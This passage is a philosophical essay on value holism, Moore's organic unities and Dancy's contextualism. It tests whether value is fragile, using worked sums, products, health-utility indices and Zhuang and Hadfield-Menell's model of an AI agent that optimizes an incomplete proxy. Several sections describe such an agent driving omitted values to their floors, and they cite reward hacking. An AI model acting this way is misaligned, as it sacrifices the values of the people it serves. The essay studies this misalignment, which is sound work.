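Suppose A takes pleasure in believing that B admires him. Most people think the pleasure is worth more if B does admire A than if B is indifferent to him or loathes him. This is a problem for Moore, who thought a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its intrinsic properties, which are roughly the properties it has regardless of its surroundings. A's pleasure might feel exactly the same in all three cases, and Moore would then have to give it the same intrinsic value in each.

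Moore's solution was to let a whole be worth more or less than the sum of its parts. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica*, he considers calling such a whole an "organic unity", a phrase he took from admirers of Hegel, whose use of it he criticized. Fletcher illustrates the idea with numbers. A's pleasure is worth +5 wherever it occurs. B's admiration is worth +5, B's indifference 0 and B's loathing −5. Together, the pleasure and the admiration are worth +20, although the parts add up to only 10. The pleasure with indifference is worth +3, and the pleasure with loathing is worth −10, although the parts of that last whole add up to 0.

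Dancy can assign the pleasure a different value in each case. Fletcher suggests +5 when B admires A and −5 when B loathes him. Adding the value of B's attitude brings the first case to +10, which is 10 short of Moore's total, and the second to −10, which matches Moore's. But Fletcher chose these numbers only to show that the pleasure's value can vary. Dancy could instead give the pleasure +15 when B admires A, which would bring the total to Moore's +20.

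The last column of the next table gives the value the pleasure would need on Dancy's approach to match the totals on Moore's approach, if B's attitudes keep the values Fletcher gives them.

| B's attitude to A | Sum of Moore's fixed values | Moore's extra value for the whole | Total | Dancy's value for the pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admiration | 5 + 5 = 10 | +10 | +20 | +15 |
| Indifference | 5 + 0 = 5 | −2 | +3 | +3 |
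| Loathing | 5 − 5 = 0 | −10 | −10 | −5 |

Dancy's limited rejection of additivism makes no difference here. He thinks that a part can contribute less value to a whole than it has within that whole, but never more, so the whole can be worth less than the sum of the values its parts have within it, but not more. He therefore can't get a total of +20 from a pleasure and an admiration worth +5 each. At least one of them has to be worth more in that context, as the pleasure is in the table.

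### Why the totals can always agree

Whatever numbers we use in place of Fletcher's, each approach can give the same totals as the other. We can turn Moore's scoring into Dancy's by moving the extra value that Moore assigns to the whole into one of the parts. To go the other way, we fix each part's value at what it is worth on its own and assign the difference from Dancy's total to the whole. This works for any number of parts, and for both positive and negative values.

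There is usually more than one way to do the first conversion. Dancy could also reach −10 in the case of loathing by leaving the pleasure at +5 and giving the loathing −15. The Stanford Encyclopedia's supplement raises the same issue about pleasure in another person's suffering, where we could say either that the pleasure is bad because of the suffering or that the suffering is worse because someone enjoys it. Dancy needs a reason to choose one description over the other, and the total can't provide it because it is the same either way. Moore doesn't need such a reason, because he assigns the badness to the combination.

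Other arguments between the two camps also don't affect the totals. Brown objects that Dancy's approach produces more values than anyone can use, because it gives one pleasure a value by itself and further values as a part of other things. Fletcher replies that Moore needs just as many evaluations, since where Dancy assigns three values to one pleasure, Moore assigns one value to each of three combinations. Fletcher calls this a stand-off, but thinks Dancy may have the advantage because Dancy's description is closer to what people think they are judging. If we learn that a man whose punishment we approved of was innocent, it seems to us that we have changed our minds about the same punishment, rather than that we are now evaluating a different object.

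In other cases Moore's description seems more natural. Someone might care a great deal about his stamp collection and only slightly about his children. It is good to care about one's children, even slightly, and there is nothing wrong with loving stamps. But the proportion between the two concerns is bad, and proportion is a fact about the combination.

The disagreement between Moore and Dancy doesn't settle whether reasons change valence, either. Suppose you can give A the pleasure of believing that B admires him, but you can't change what B really thinks. If B admires A, the total value rises by 15, from +5 to +20. If B is indifferent, it rises by 3, from 0 to +3. If B loathes A, it falls by 5, from −5 to −10. On the simple principle that links reasons to improvements, the fact that your act would give A this pleasure is a reason to act in the first two cases and a reason not to in the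 third. This is holism about reasons, and it follows from Moore's numbers even though he keeps the value of the pleasure fixed at +5.

Dancy's column lists the same gains and losses, since it records how much difference the pleasure makes to the whole. Moore accepts these differences but describes them differently. The pleasure makes the whole better in both the admiration and indifference cases, but by different amounts. Additivism and invariabilism can't both be true of those two cases, even though no reason has changed valence. Value holism can therefore be true where every reason keeps its valence.

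Suppose that, on a scale where extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 100, the endless loop of one superb experience is worth 1, though its happiness considered alone would be worth 60. A follower of Moore can say that the happiness is still worth 60, but that combining so much happiness with so little novelty adds a value of −59. A follower of Dancy can say that happiness without novelty is worth only 1. They really disagree about how good the happiness in the loop is. But they give the loop the same value, they would accept and refuse the same gambles on it, and they can agree that an agent which brought it about had wasted the future. Fragility is a claim about the value of whole futures, so its truth or falsity cannot show which of them is right.

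## Testing fragility when each dimension's contribution is fixed

An atomist who wants to accept fragility needs an example in which leaving out a dimension ruins the future even though each dimension always counts in the same direction. A sum is the obvious candidate, because in a sum the value of extra happiness doesn't depend on how much novelty there is.

Each term of a sum can also have diminishing returns. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a flat. Its size of 40 square metres has a "subvalue" of 1, its central location has 2 and its monthly cost of £500 has −1, so its utility is 2. Each attribute has its own rule for subvalues, and the rule for size could make the second 40 square metres add less than the first. The utility is still additive as long as the subvalue of a given size doesn't depend on the location or the cost.

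### What happens to an omitted dimension

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built a model of an agent that has only part of someone's values. They describe the state of the world with a list of numbers, one for each dimension the person cares about, and assume that the person always prefers more of each. Each dimension has a minimum, and raising any of them uses up some of a shared, limited resource. The person gives the agent a proxy that includes some of the dimensions and increases with each of them. The agent can change the world in any way the resource limit allows, as long as it eventually gets the proxy as high as possible.

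Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the world settles into a final state, every dimension omitted from the proxy is at its minimum in that state. Suppose an agent cares about happiness but is indifferent to novelty, and it has stopped at a state with some novelty left. It could remove a little novelty and spend the freed budget on happiness. That would raise the proxy, so the state can't be final.

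Economists have a similar result. According to *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026), Holmström and Milgrom proved in 1991 that agents with several tasks shift effort from those that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure.

The proof depends on the assumption that removing novelty always frees something the agent can use. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2020), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, complained that the result relied heavily on assumptions of this sort. Critics of the boredom case point out that an agent that finds novelty useful will keep some of it as a means. The theorem therefore covers only dimensions for which the agent has no use, or no further use.

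The proof does not use the true value function. As Neth (2026) points out in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical study of the model, only the proxy has to increase with the dimensions it contains. An omitted dimension therefore falls to its floor whether true value is a sum, a product or some other function of the dimensions. The rule for combining them affects only how bad that is.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do assume that true value rises with every dimension. Its philosophical counterpart is the Strong Pareto principle, which Hedden and Muñoz defend against recent counterexamples in *Dimensions of Value*. On this principle, one thing is better than another overall if it is better along one dimension and at least as good along all the others. If we also accept the simple principle that links reasons to improvements, raising a dimension always counts in favour of an act and lowering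 one always counts against it. No reason changes valence in this model, so any damage the agent does in it is consistent with atomism.

### An example with two dimensions

Neth's main example has two dimensions, *x* and *y*, which could be happiness and beauty. The value of an outcome is *x* + *y*. Neither dimension can go below 0, and an outcome is within the cost limit only if 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

Each extra unit of a dimension doubles the amount of the budget that dimension uses, so an even split gives the highest total. With 10 for each dimension, 2ˣ = 2ʸ = 10, so *x* and *y* are each about 3.32 and the total is about 6.64. An agent that cares only about *x* pushes *y* down to 0, which still uses 2⁰ = 1, and puts the other 19 into *x*. That makes 2ˣ = 19, so *x* is about 4.25. Since *y* is 0, the total is also about 4.25, or 64% of the best total.

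Whether the agent has made things worse than they were depends on where it started. The total has fallen from 6 to 4.25 if *x* and *y* were both 3, but risen from 4 to 4.25 if both were 2. The mild form of SHORTFALL holds either way, because the agent ends below the best outcome it could have reached, but the stronger form holds only if the total started above 4.25.

When the agent moves from 3 and 3 to 4.25 and 0, it gains 1.25 units of *x* and loses 3 units of *y*. The gain in happiness still counts in favour of what it did, but the loss of beauty outweighs it. Each unit of *x* or *y* is worth 1 throughout, but the rate at which the agent has to exchange them changes. Gaining another unit of *x* means losing about one unit of *y* when the two are equal, and about 19 when *y* is close to 0.

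The agent stops there only because *y* can't go any lower. Suppose it could, so that a world can be ugly as well as plain. The best outcome is still 3.32 of each, but the agent now ends up somewhere else:

| Floor of *y* | Final *x* | Final total | Share of the best total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 | 64% |
| −2 | 4.30 | 2.30 | 35% |
| −4.3 | 4.32 | 0.02 | 0.3% |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 | −85% |

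With a floor of −10, the total is well below zero. The agent gives up ten more units of *y* than it did with a floor of 0 and gains only about 0.07 more of *x*. It gives *y* no weight, so it keeps trading even though, by the end, the rate is more than 20,000 units of *y* for one unit of *x*.

### When the loss has no limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also identify the condition under which the loss can be as large as one likes. Neth calls it Compactness. It requires that, ignoring the floors, the set of all states within the cost limit and worth at least *u* is compact for every level of value *u*. A set is compact if it doesn't go on forever in any direction and includes its own boundary. Roughly, then, anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction will eventually either exceed the cost limit or reach states worth less than *u*.

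If Compactness holds, then for every incomplete proxy and every level *u*, a low enough floor on an omitted dimension guarantees that true value ends up no higher than *u*. Without Compactness, there is no such guarantee. Neth's example satisfies the condition. Since 2ˣ can't exceed 20, *x* can't exceed about 4.32, so the total eventually drops below any given level as *y* keeps falling.

Additive value is one of the conditions that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove to be jointly sufficient for Compactness. Value and cost must both be sums with one term for each dimension, the value gained per unit of cost must shrink towards zero as a dimension grows, and the cost of raising a dimension must never become negligible. Additivity is an advantage for our purposes because an atomist about value already assumes it. The NeurIPS reviewer called it an incredibly strong assumption, which is a fair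 criticism of a model that is supposed to cover human values in general.

Some sums don't satisfy the condition. In another of Neth's examples, value is *x* + 2*y* and the constraint is *x* + *y* ≤ 5. Giving up a unit of *x* allows one more unit of *y*, which is worth twice as much. An agent that leaves out *x* and cares only about *y* therefore still brings about the best outcome. But an agent that cares only about *x* achieves a value of 5 instead of 10 if both floors are 0, and a value of 0 if the floor of *y* is −5.

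Neth thinks Compactness is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because it implies only what would happen if the floors were low enough, and they may not be. The world in which *x* and *y* both start at 2 satisfies Compactness, yet the agent improves that world.

It is too strong because it rules out every value function that has a lower limit, although proxies can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth replaces *x* + *y* with the function 1/(1 + e⁻⁽ˣ⁺ʸ⁾), which always lies between 0 and 1. This function ranks all the outcomes as the sum did, and the agent still drives *y* to its floor, but Compactness fails. The size of the loss changes too. If we measure value from the point where *x* and *y* are both 0, the agent's outcome is now worth about 97% of the best one, whereas it was worth 64% on the sum. (The new function isn't a sum,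 but more *x* and more *y* still always make an outcome better.)

### Balance

Neth proposes two other conditions, one for each form of SHORTFALL. Minimal Balance holds if every best feasible outcome has at least one omitted dimension above its floor. In that case, an agent that takes all the omitted dimensions to their floors can't reach a best outcome. Actual Balance holds if some omitted dimension is above its floor today, and every feasible outcome with that dimension at its floor is worse than today. Such an agent then eventually makes things worse than they are now.

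Minimal Balance holds in the example with the budget of 20, because the best outcome has 3.32 units of *y*. Actual Balance holds there if the world starts at 3 and 3, but not if it starts at 2 and 2. Neth also describes a university department that maximizes the number of papers it publishes. If its papers have some significance now, and no number of insignificant papers would make up for losing that significance, Actual Balance holds and the policy will eventually do harm.

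Neth supports the Minimal Balance condition by comparing the dimensions to people bargaining over a fixed budget. A good settlement would presumably leave something for the people whom the proxy doesn't represent. I find the comparison only mildly persuasive, because a dimension can't be treated unfairly. When value is *x* + 2*y*, the best outcome spends the whole budget on *y*, and this isn't unfair to anyone. Actual Balance seems easier to defend case by case, because most people can name something that a simple metric leaves out and that they wouldn't give up entirely for any improvement in the metric.

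Minimal Balance depends only on which outcomes are best, and Actual Balance only on how outcomes rank against the present. Neth considers this an advantage, since someone can accept both conditions without believing that value comes in exact quantities. But it also means that neither condition can establish RUIN, because a ranking can show that the agent's outcome is worse than the best one without showing whether it is worth 97%, 64% or 1% as much.

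### How much a sum can lose

Suppose that ten dimensions share a budget of 10, and that each is worth the square root of its share. The best plan gives 1 to each dimension, for a total of 10 × √1 = 10. An agent that leaves one out gives 10/9 to each of the other nine, for a total of 9 × √(10/9), or about 9.49, which is about 95% of the best total. The omitted dimension contributes nothing, but its share of the budget slightly raises the value of each of the others. In general, an agent that keeps *k* of the ten dimensions gets √(*k*/10) of the best total, which is 71% if it keeps five and still 32% if it keeps only one.

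There is a limit to what any sum can lose in this way. The agent could have chosen the best outcome, so the outcome it did choose must be at least as good on the dimensions it cares about, taken together. Only the omitted dimension can make the result worse. So the loss is never more than what that dimension contributes in the best outcome minus what it contributes at its floor. With ten dimensions, this limit is 1, and the actual loss is about 0.51. In Neth's example with a floor of 0, the limit is 3.32 and the actual loss is about 2.40. (An agent that also gives the wrong weights to the dimensions it keeps, like those that Cross and colleagues study, can lose more.)

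The limit becomes quite strict if no dimension can contribute less than zero. The contributions in the best outcome add up to its whole value, so at most one dimension can account for more than half of it. Omitting that dimension might be ruinous, but omitting any other would remove less than half the value. RUIN therefore cannot hold for a sum of this kind, because it requires more than one dimension whose omission leaves almost nothing.

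Value can still be fragile when each dimension's contribution is fixed, and Forethought gives some reasons to expect this. On views where value is proportional to resources, the value of the future is a sum over parcels of resources, each of which contributes independently. Forethought thinks that the best use of a parcel probably produces much more value than almost any other use. Suppose the best use is worth 1,000 per galaxy and no other use is worth more than 1. An agent that gives the best use no weight will achieve at most 0.1% of the possible value.

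There is little evidence for such extreme differences. Forethought cites a survey in which more than half of the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. It also quotes Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love, though it thinks this is probably hyperbole. A ratio of two would halve the value of the future, which is enough to meet Forethought's threshold but far short of RUIN. The larger ratios depend on what very different minds might be able to experience, and nobody knows much about that.

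The essay *When Goodharting is optimal* gives a different explanation of why optimizing a proxy seems dangerous. It describes a robot that is unsure which of two reward functions is correct and can pursue one only at the expense of the other. If returns are linear, the robot's best choice can be to pursue only the more likely one, but if returns diminish, it does better to spend time on both. The essay concludes that part of our fear of over-optimized proxies comes from knowing that our values aren't linear.

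This is partly right. If each of the ten dimensions were worth its share of the budget, every way of dividing the budget would give a total of 10, and leaving out a dimension wouldn't lower the total. With square roots, leaving one out lowers it by 5%. That is far from ruin, so diminishing returns can explain SHORTFALL without establishing RUIN. Linear values aren't always safe either, as the case of the galaxies shows. The essay's reassurance also depends on the correct function being among those the robot is considering, which is false of an agent with a missing dimension.

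### Floors below zero

A sum can satisfy RUIN if the floors are low enough. In Neth's example, if *x* = *y* = 0 stands for extinction and both floors are −4.3, an agent that leaves out either *x* or *y* ends up with a total of about 0.02, while the best total is still 6.64. Each omission therefore leaves about 0.3% of the achievable value, although every unit of *x* and *y* is worth exactly 1 in every outcome. An atomist can coherently accept all of this, so fragility, even in the form of RUIN, does not presuppose holism.

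Our own values may have floors like these where suffering is concerned. Forethought doubts that there is any limit to how bad a future can be, since it seems that a terrible future could always be made twice as bad by making it bigger. If freedom from suffering is one term in a sum, that term could fall low enough to cancel out all the others.

But an agent that ignores suffering has no reason to maximize it, and will allow more only as long as doing so saves resources. In Neth's example, lowering *y* always saves resources, but the savings soon become tiny. Taking *y* from −5 to −10 frees only about 0.03 of a budget of 20. In a more realistic case, causing further suffering would at some point require extra resources, and an indifferent agent would stop there. The relevant floor is the level of suffering that requires the fewest resources from the agent, which might be terrible but is probably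 much less bad than the worst level imaginable.

The boredom case is harder for an atomist to explain. An empty universe contains no novelty, and the endless loop contains almost none. In a sum, the lack of novelty counts almost equally against both, so the main difference between them is the loop's happiness. Suppose again that extinction is worth 0, the best feasible future is worth 100, and the loop's happiness considered alone is worth 60. If the loop and the empty universe differ only in happiness and novelty, the loop must be worth about 60 and can't be worth 1.

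An atomist could bring the value down to 1 by treating repetition, which the loop contains and the empty universe doesn't, as bad in itself and giving it a value of −59. But in a sum, repetition would still contribute −59 without the happiness. A mind that replayed a neutral experience forever, neither pleasant nor unpleasant, would then be worth −59, and extinction would be far better. Someone could consistently believe this, but many people who find the happy loop worthless would presumably find the neutral loop worthless too, rather than much worse than extinction. If they also think happiness is worth a great deal in a varied life, no sum of happiness, novelty and repetition can represent what they believe.

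## Testing fragility when dimensions affect one another

Suppose someone values happiness highly in a varied life but finds an endless loop worthless, whether it is happy or neutral. They can express this view as a product but not as a sum. If we score happiness and novelty from 0 to 10 and multiply the scores, a happy and varied future gets 10 × 10 = 100. A happy loop with a novelty of 0.1 gets 10 × 0.1 = 1, and a neutral loop gets 0 × 0.1 = 0, the same as an empty universe. No separate penalty for repetition is necessary, because low novelty already reduces the value of the happiness.

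In a product, happiness and novelty are complements, meaning that each is worth more when there is more of the other. (If each were worth less, they would be substitutes.)

### Ten dimensions multiplied

As before, ten dimensions share a budget of 10, but value is now the product of the shares instead of the sum of their square roots. The best plan still gives 1 to each dimension, for a value of 1. An agent that leaves one dimension out maximizes the product of the other nine by giving each 10/9, which raises their product to about 2.58. But the tenth share is 0, so the true value is 0. With square roots, the same omission reduced the value by only 5%.

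The result is the same whichever dimension the agent leaves out, so all ten are critical at once. A product therefore satisfies RUIN without any floors below zero, which a sum can't do.

However, most of the value is lost only if the omitted dimension's share falls close to zero. If the agent leaves a tenth of the ideal amount of novelty in the world, perhaps because it finds novelty useful, the other nine dimensions get 1.1 each and the value is about 0.24. If it leaves a hundredth, the value is about 0.026. So a fairly small amount of novelty, produced as a by-product, would preserve a good part of the future's value, but the cheesecake eater that explores one galaxy out of a billion keeps far too little novelty for this.

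### Between a sum and a product

A single formula covers the ground between adding and multiplying:

U = (mean of xᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

xᵢ is the share of dimension *i*, and the symbol ^ means "to the power of". Calculating U means raising each share to the power ρ, averaging the results, and raising that average to the power 1/ρ. When ρ is 1, U is the ordinary average of the shares. As ρ approaches 0, U approaches the tenth root of their product.

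For any ρ between 0 and 1, the best plan gives 1 to each dimension, so U is 1. If the agent leaves one dimension out, it gives 10/9 to each of the other nine. Raising each amount to the power ρ and taking the mean over all ten dimensions gives 0.9 × (10/9)^ρ, which equals 0.9^(1 − ρ). Raising this mean to the power 1/ρ gives 0.9^((1/ρ) − 1), the fraction of the best value that remains.

| ρ | Fraction left after omitting one dimension of ten |
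|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 90% |
| 0.25 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 39% |
| 0.05 | 14% |
| 0.02 | 0.6% |
| approaching 0 | approaching 0% |

Value can therefore be fragile without being an exact product, but with ten dimensions it has to be close to a product. At ρ = 0.1 the dimensions interact strongly, yet more than a third of the value remains. So the claim that the dimensions of value interact does not by itself imply RUIN.

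They have not committed themselves to holism either, because for every ρ above 0, more of any dimension makes the outcome better. Suppose ρ is 0.1 and happiness rises from 1 to 2. If the other nine dimensions are all at 1, U rises by about 0.074. If novelty is at 0 and the other eight are at 1, U rises by about 0.029. Without novelty, the extra happiness adds less than half as much value, but it still counts in favour of the outcome.

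### The same ranking but a different loss

At ρ = 0.5, the agent keeps 90% of the best value under U, compared with 95% for the same plan under the sum of square roots. The two functions still rank all outcomes in the same order, because U is the square of the average square root, and squaring positive numbers doesn't change which is larger. The gap widens as ρ falls. At ρ = 0.1, the agent keeps 39% under U, compared with 91% under a sum of the shares raised to the power 0.1, although these two functions also rank all outcomes in the same order.

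A product is related to a sum of logarithms in the same way, since the logarithm of happiness × novelty is the logarithm of happiness plus the logarithm of novelty. A world with 9 units of happiness and 1 of novelty has a product of 9, and its natural logarithms add up to 2.20. A world with 4 of each has a product of 16, and its logarithms add up to 2.77. As long as all the amounts are positive, the world with the higher product always has the higher sum. Doubling happiness adds 0.69 to the sum however much novelty there is. An atomist who cares only about how outcomes rank can thus treat the product as a sum in a different notation.

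Gambles can still show that the interaction is real. Suppose happiness and novelty can each be at 10 or 1. One gamble gives an even chance of both being at 10 or both at 1. Another gives an even chance of happiness at 10 and novelty at 1, or the reverse. Any sum of separate values for happiness and novelty makes the gambles equally good, because both gambles give each dimension an even chance of being at 10. If the values are multiplied instead, the first gamble is worth (100 + 1)/2 = 50.5 and the second is worth 10. A person who strongly prefers the first gamble values happiness and novelty as complements, whatever notation they use.

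Decision analysts, who help people choose between options with several attributes, use tests like this. *Multiplicative Utility Functions* gives conditions under which a person's utility function must be either a product or a sum. The conditions involve only trade-offs between two attributes at a time or gambles over one attribute, so a decision maker may be able to check them. The paper sketches an application to a six-attribute planning problem in Mexico City.

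One can also ask about the sizes of differences without using gambles. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions*, an operations research paper, bases its theory on "preference differences", or how much more someone prefers one option to another. In a later work on the same subject, Smith and Dyer (2022) debate whether an additive function from an earlier study deserves the name "measurable". Smith points out that mutual preferential independence guarantees an additive function. Roughly, this condition holds when a person's trade-offs among some attributes don't depend on the levels of the rest. Because the condition concerns rankings, a function that gets the ranking right may still get the sizes of the differences wrong.

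RUIN is about the size of a loss, so it matters which function is right. Forethought's scale is based on gambles, so a product and its logarithm represent different views about what is good.

The product also can't be converted into a sum of logarithms when a dimension is zero, because 0 has no logarithm. In a product, every future with exactly zero novelty is worth 0, however happy it is, and no sum can reproduce this. If happiness made no difference among futures without novelty, the happiness term in the sum would have to be the same at every level of happiness, so happiness would make no difference in a varied future either.

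However, the case is holistic only when a share is exactly zero, and RUIN doesn't require that. If no share can fall below 0.001, omitting any one of the ten dimensions leaves about 0.26% of the best value, and more of any dimension still makes every outcome better. An atomist about reasons can accept this kind of fragility, but a value atomist can't, because the same happiness adds different amounts of value to different futures.

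### Consciousness, reality and repetition

Yudkowsky doesn't give a formula, so his three cases leave open whether each missing dimension cancels the worth of the others or only reduces it. Dancy's distinctions help separate these possibilities.

In the example of the agent that makes discoveries nobody experiences, consciousness could be an enabler of the value of discovery. We can test this by comparing two universes without conscious beings. In one, machines prove theorems and map the galaxies. In the other, the same machines pile up stones. If the two universes are equally worthless, although discoveries are good when someone is there to appreciate them, then discovery is a reason in one context but not in the other, as holism claims. If the universe with the theorems is even slightly better, the lack of consciousness is only an attenuator, which an atomist can accept.

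A third reading requires neither role. Perhaps the joy of discovering is the only reason in favour, and discovery matters only as a way of producing it. When nobody is conscious, that joy is missing, but no reason has changed its valence.

Yudkowsky writes that a universe with nobody to witness it "might as well not be", which suits the first and third readings better than the second. But he also describes the agent as lacking "the valuation of subjective experience", which suggests that experience is something to value and not just a condition on the value of other things. It could be both, as in the product discovery × experience, where each factor counts in favour, but only when the other is present. Dancy's promise example lacks this symmetry, because freedom from duress gives Anna no reason of its own to help Ben.

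The same options arise for the mind that feels it has helped a friend when there is no friend. The false feeling may be worthless, worth less than a true one, or worth just as much, with only the separate good of real help missing. Only the first option is holism. A fourth option is that falsehood is a flipper, which makes the pleasant feeling bad. All four fit Yudkowsky's remark that the feelings and their objects together would make a good future.

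Repetition is the easiest case to put into numbers. Suppose the mind plays a superb experience a billion times, and the first playing is worth 1. A billion different experiences worth 1 each would total a billion, but the loop's total depends on what the later playings are worth.

| Worth of each later playing | Total for a billion playings | Role of repetition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 billion | None |
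| 0.1 | About 100 million | Attenuator |
| 1/*n* for the *n*th playing | About 21 | Attenuator |
| Half of the one before | About 2 | Attenuator |
| 0 | 1 | Disabler |
| −1 | About −1 billion | Flipper |

Only the last two rows are holistic in Dancy's sense. In the row where each playing is worth half of the one before, the billionth playing still counts in favour, though by a tiny amount. The loop's total value is 2 in that row and 1 in the next, out of a possible billion. Both totals are almost nothing, and it is hard to believe that anyone could detect the difference by intuition.

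Fragility depends on how steeply the worth declines. A loop in which every repeat keeps a tenth of its original worth still achieves 10% of the possible value, which would be a terrible waste but not RUIN. A defender of the boredom case therefore has to argue for steep attenuation or something stronger, but doesn't have to say which.

### A product model of the future

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* also gives a numerical version of its product model, in which the value of the future is the product of *N* factors drawn independently and at random from between 0 and 1. The expected average of the factors is 0.5 for any *N*. The expected value of the future is 2⁻ᴺ, because the expected product of independent quantities is the product of their expected values. With five factors, this is about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile scores about 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile scores about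 0.48. Fewer than one future in a thousand therefore scores above 0.5, whereas half would if the score were the average of the factors.

This supports NARROW TARGET if the real factors resemble the model's, but it is little evidence about RUIN, because the model has no agent optimizing anything. Suppose we add an agent that perfects four of the five factors and has no effect on the fifth. The expected value of the future rises to 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The agent ruins the future only if its work on the four pushes the fifth close to zero, as happens to omitted dimensions in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

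The essay's examples are also milder than Yudkowsky's. Alongside the happy, free clones, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a wide variety of happy engineered drones, who presumably lack autonomy. They say that either future could fall far short of ideal, which is a much weaker claim than that it would be worth almost nothing. They compare these futures to the life of a person for whom everything is going very well except for chronic pain or severe depression. They suggest that this person's wellbeing might be much closer to that of the median life than to that of the best lives. This is a large loss, but few people would call the median life nearly worthless.

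One reader objected to the model's practical implications in the comments on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay. The reader argued that if value is the product of a great many factors, we will get many of them wrong whatever we do to improve the future, and the result will still be an extreme failure. It would therefore be better to concentrate on the possibility that value is less fragile, where success would achieve far more. The reply was that this holds for a hundred factors, but maybe not for five.

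Arithmetic supports the reply. If five factors all stand at 0.5, perfecting one of them raises the product from about 0.03 to 0.06. With a hundred factors, perfecting one raises it from about 8 × 10⁻³¹ to 16 × 10⁻³¹. Another suggestion in the reply was to improve all the factors together. Raising every factor from 0.5 to 0.9 gives a product of 0.59 with five factors, but only about 0.00003 with a hundred. The objection is about where to direct our efforts, though, so it doesn't count against the claim that value is fragile. If anything, it starts from the premise that the product is very fragile.

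A more basic problem is that a product of numbers between 0 and 1 can't be negative, while some futures would surely be worse than extinction. But if some factors can be negative, the valence of other factors can change. Total utilitarianism, which Moorhouse and MacAskill mention as a view on which value is multiplicative, can be written as the number of people times their average welfare. Adding people with average welfare makes the world better if that average is +5 and worse if it is −5, so the size of the population counts in favour in one case and against in the other. (A utilitarian will reply that the real reason is each person's welfare, which always counts the same way.) Atomism is therefore compatible with multiplying values when all of them are positive, but may not be when some are negative.

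### How a health index combines its attributes

Researchers have measured how people combine the dimensions of health. The Health Utilities Index Mark 3 (HUI3) is a questionnaire that describes a person's health by eight attributes, each with five or six levels. *Multiattribute and single-attribute utility functions for the health utilities index mark 3* (2002) presents its scoring formula, which is based on interviews with a random sample of people aged 16 and over in Hamilton, Ontario. Part of each interview used a "standard gamble", in which people compare the certainty of one state of health with a gamble between a better state and a worse one. Forethought's scale for futures works in much the same way.

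The formula multiplies eight numbers, one for each attribute, and then rescales the result so that perfect health scores 1 and being dead scores 0:

score = 1.371 × (product of the eight numbers) − 0.371

Because of the subtraction, a state can score below zero even when no factor is negative. *A SAS macro to compute HUI summary and utility scores* (2019) gives all the coefficients in computer code, which exactly reproduced the scores for the test data in the index's manual. Each factor is 1 at the best level of its attribute. The table gives the factor at the worst level, and the score of someone at the worst level on that attribute and the best level on the other seven.

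| Attribute | Number at the worst level | Score if all else is perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Vision | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Hearing | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Ambulation (walking) | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Dexterity | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Pain | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Emotion | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Cognition | 0.42 | 0.20 |

Seven of the eight attributes can therefore each take away more than half the value of perfect health on their own. This would be impossible if the losses were simply added over the same range. The worst state scores −0.36, so the eight losses would have to add up to 1.36, and at most two of them could exceed 0.5. In HUI3, the eight individual losses add up to about 4.84.

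The attributes are complements. For someone in otherwise perfect health, falling to the worst level of emotion lowers the score by 0.74. For someone already at the worst level of cognition, the same fall lowers it by only about 0.31, from 0.20 to −0.11. If the losses simply added up, the person would score −0.54.

None of this amounts to RUIN. The most damaging single attribute leaves a fifth of the value, and it takes two attributes to bring the score below that of being dead. *The construct validity of the health utilities index mark 3*, a lung transplant study, describes the most severe level of emotion as being "so unhappy that life was not worthwhile". Taken literally, this should mean a score of 0 or less, so the formula's score of 0.26 is puzzling. The people in the survey may not have taken the words literally, or the formula may fit this state badly. Overall, it fits well. Its agreement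 with the scores that a separate survey measured directly for 73 health states was 0.88, where 1 is perfect.

Noto, Shiroiwa and colleagues (2020), in *Development of a multiplicative, multi-attribute utility function and eight single-attribute utility functions*, found the same pattern in five Japanese cities, using 774 people to fit the formula and 263 to check it. Their formula was 1.003 × product − 0.003, which is almost a pure product. The worst level of a single attribute leaves a score between 0.37 (for cognition) and 0.54 (for hearing). Agreement with directly measured scores was lower than in Ontario, at 0.742 for 53 states.

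A large loss from one attribute is not in itself evidence of interaction. *Review and Critique of Health Related Multi Attribute Utility Instruments* (Richardson, McKie and Bariola, 2011) gives the formula for another index, the EQ-5D, which works mostly by adding and subtracting. Extreme pain alone lowers its score to 0.26, which is lower than in HUI3. Nearly half of that loss comes from two fixed penalties, one for having any problem and one for having any extreme problem. These penalties do create a simple interaction. The formula applies each only once, so a second extreme problem lowers the score less than it would have by itself.

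Comparing the separate losses with the combined loss gives better evidence. Noto and colleagues measured the loss from each attribute's worst level as a fraction of the loss from having all eight at their worst. If the losses were additive, these fractions would total 1, but in the Japanese data they total 4.50. Yet completely curing any one of the eight problems always raises the score, however bad the other seven are. The form of the equation guarantees this, since all its factors are positive. HUI3 is thus an example of strong interaction without a change of valence, but we can't use it to find out whether people's preferences about health ever reverse.

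## Testing whether context-dependence by itself makes value fragile

Value can be fragile without holism. To show that holism doesn't require value to be fragile, we need only one coherent, holistic value function under which an agent can leave out a dimension and lose little value.

Suppose someone judges a civilization by its greatest achievement, so the value of a future is its level of art or its level of science, whichever is higher. The civilization has ten units of effort, and each unit raises one of the two levels by 1.

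If science and art are both at 0, raising science to 4 makes the future better by 4. If art is already at 6, raising science from 0 to 4 does not make the future any better. On the simple principle linking reasons to improvements, the gain in science is a reason to act only in the first case. A gain in art can likewise fail to be a reason when science is ahead, so either dimension can lose its valence, as holism allows.

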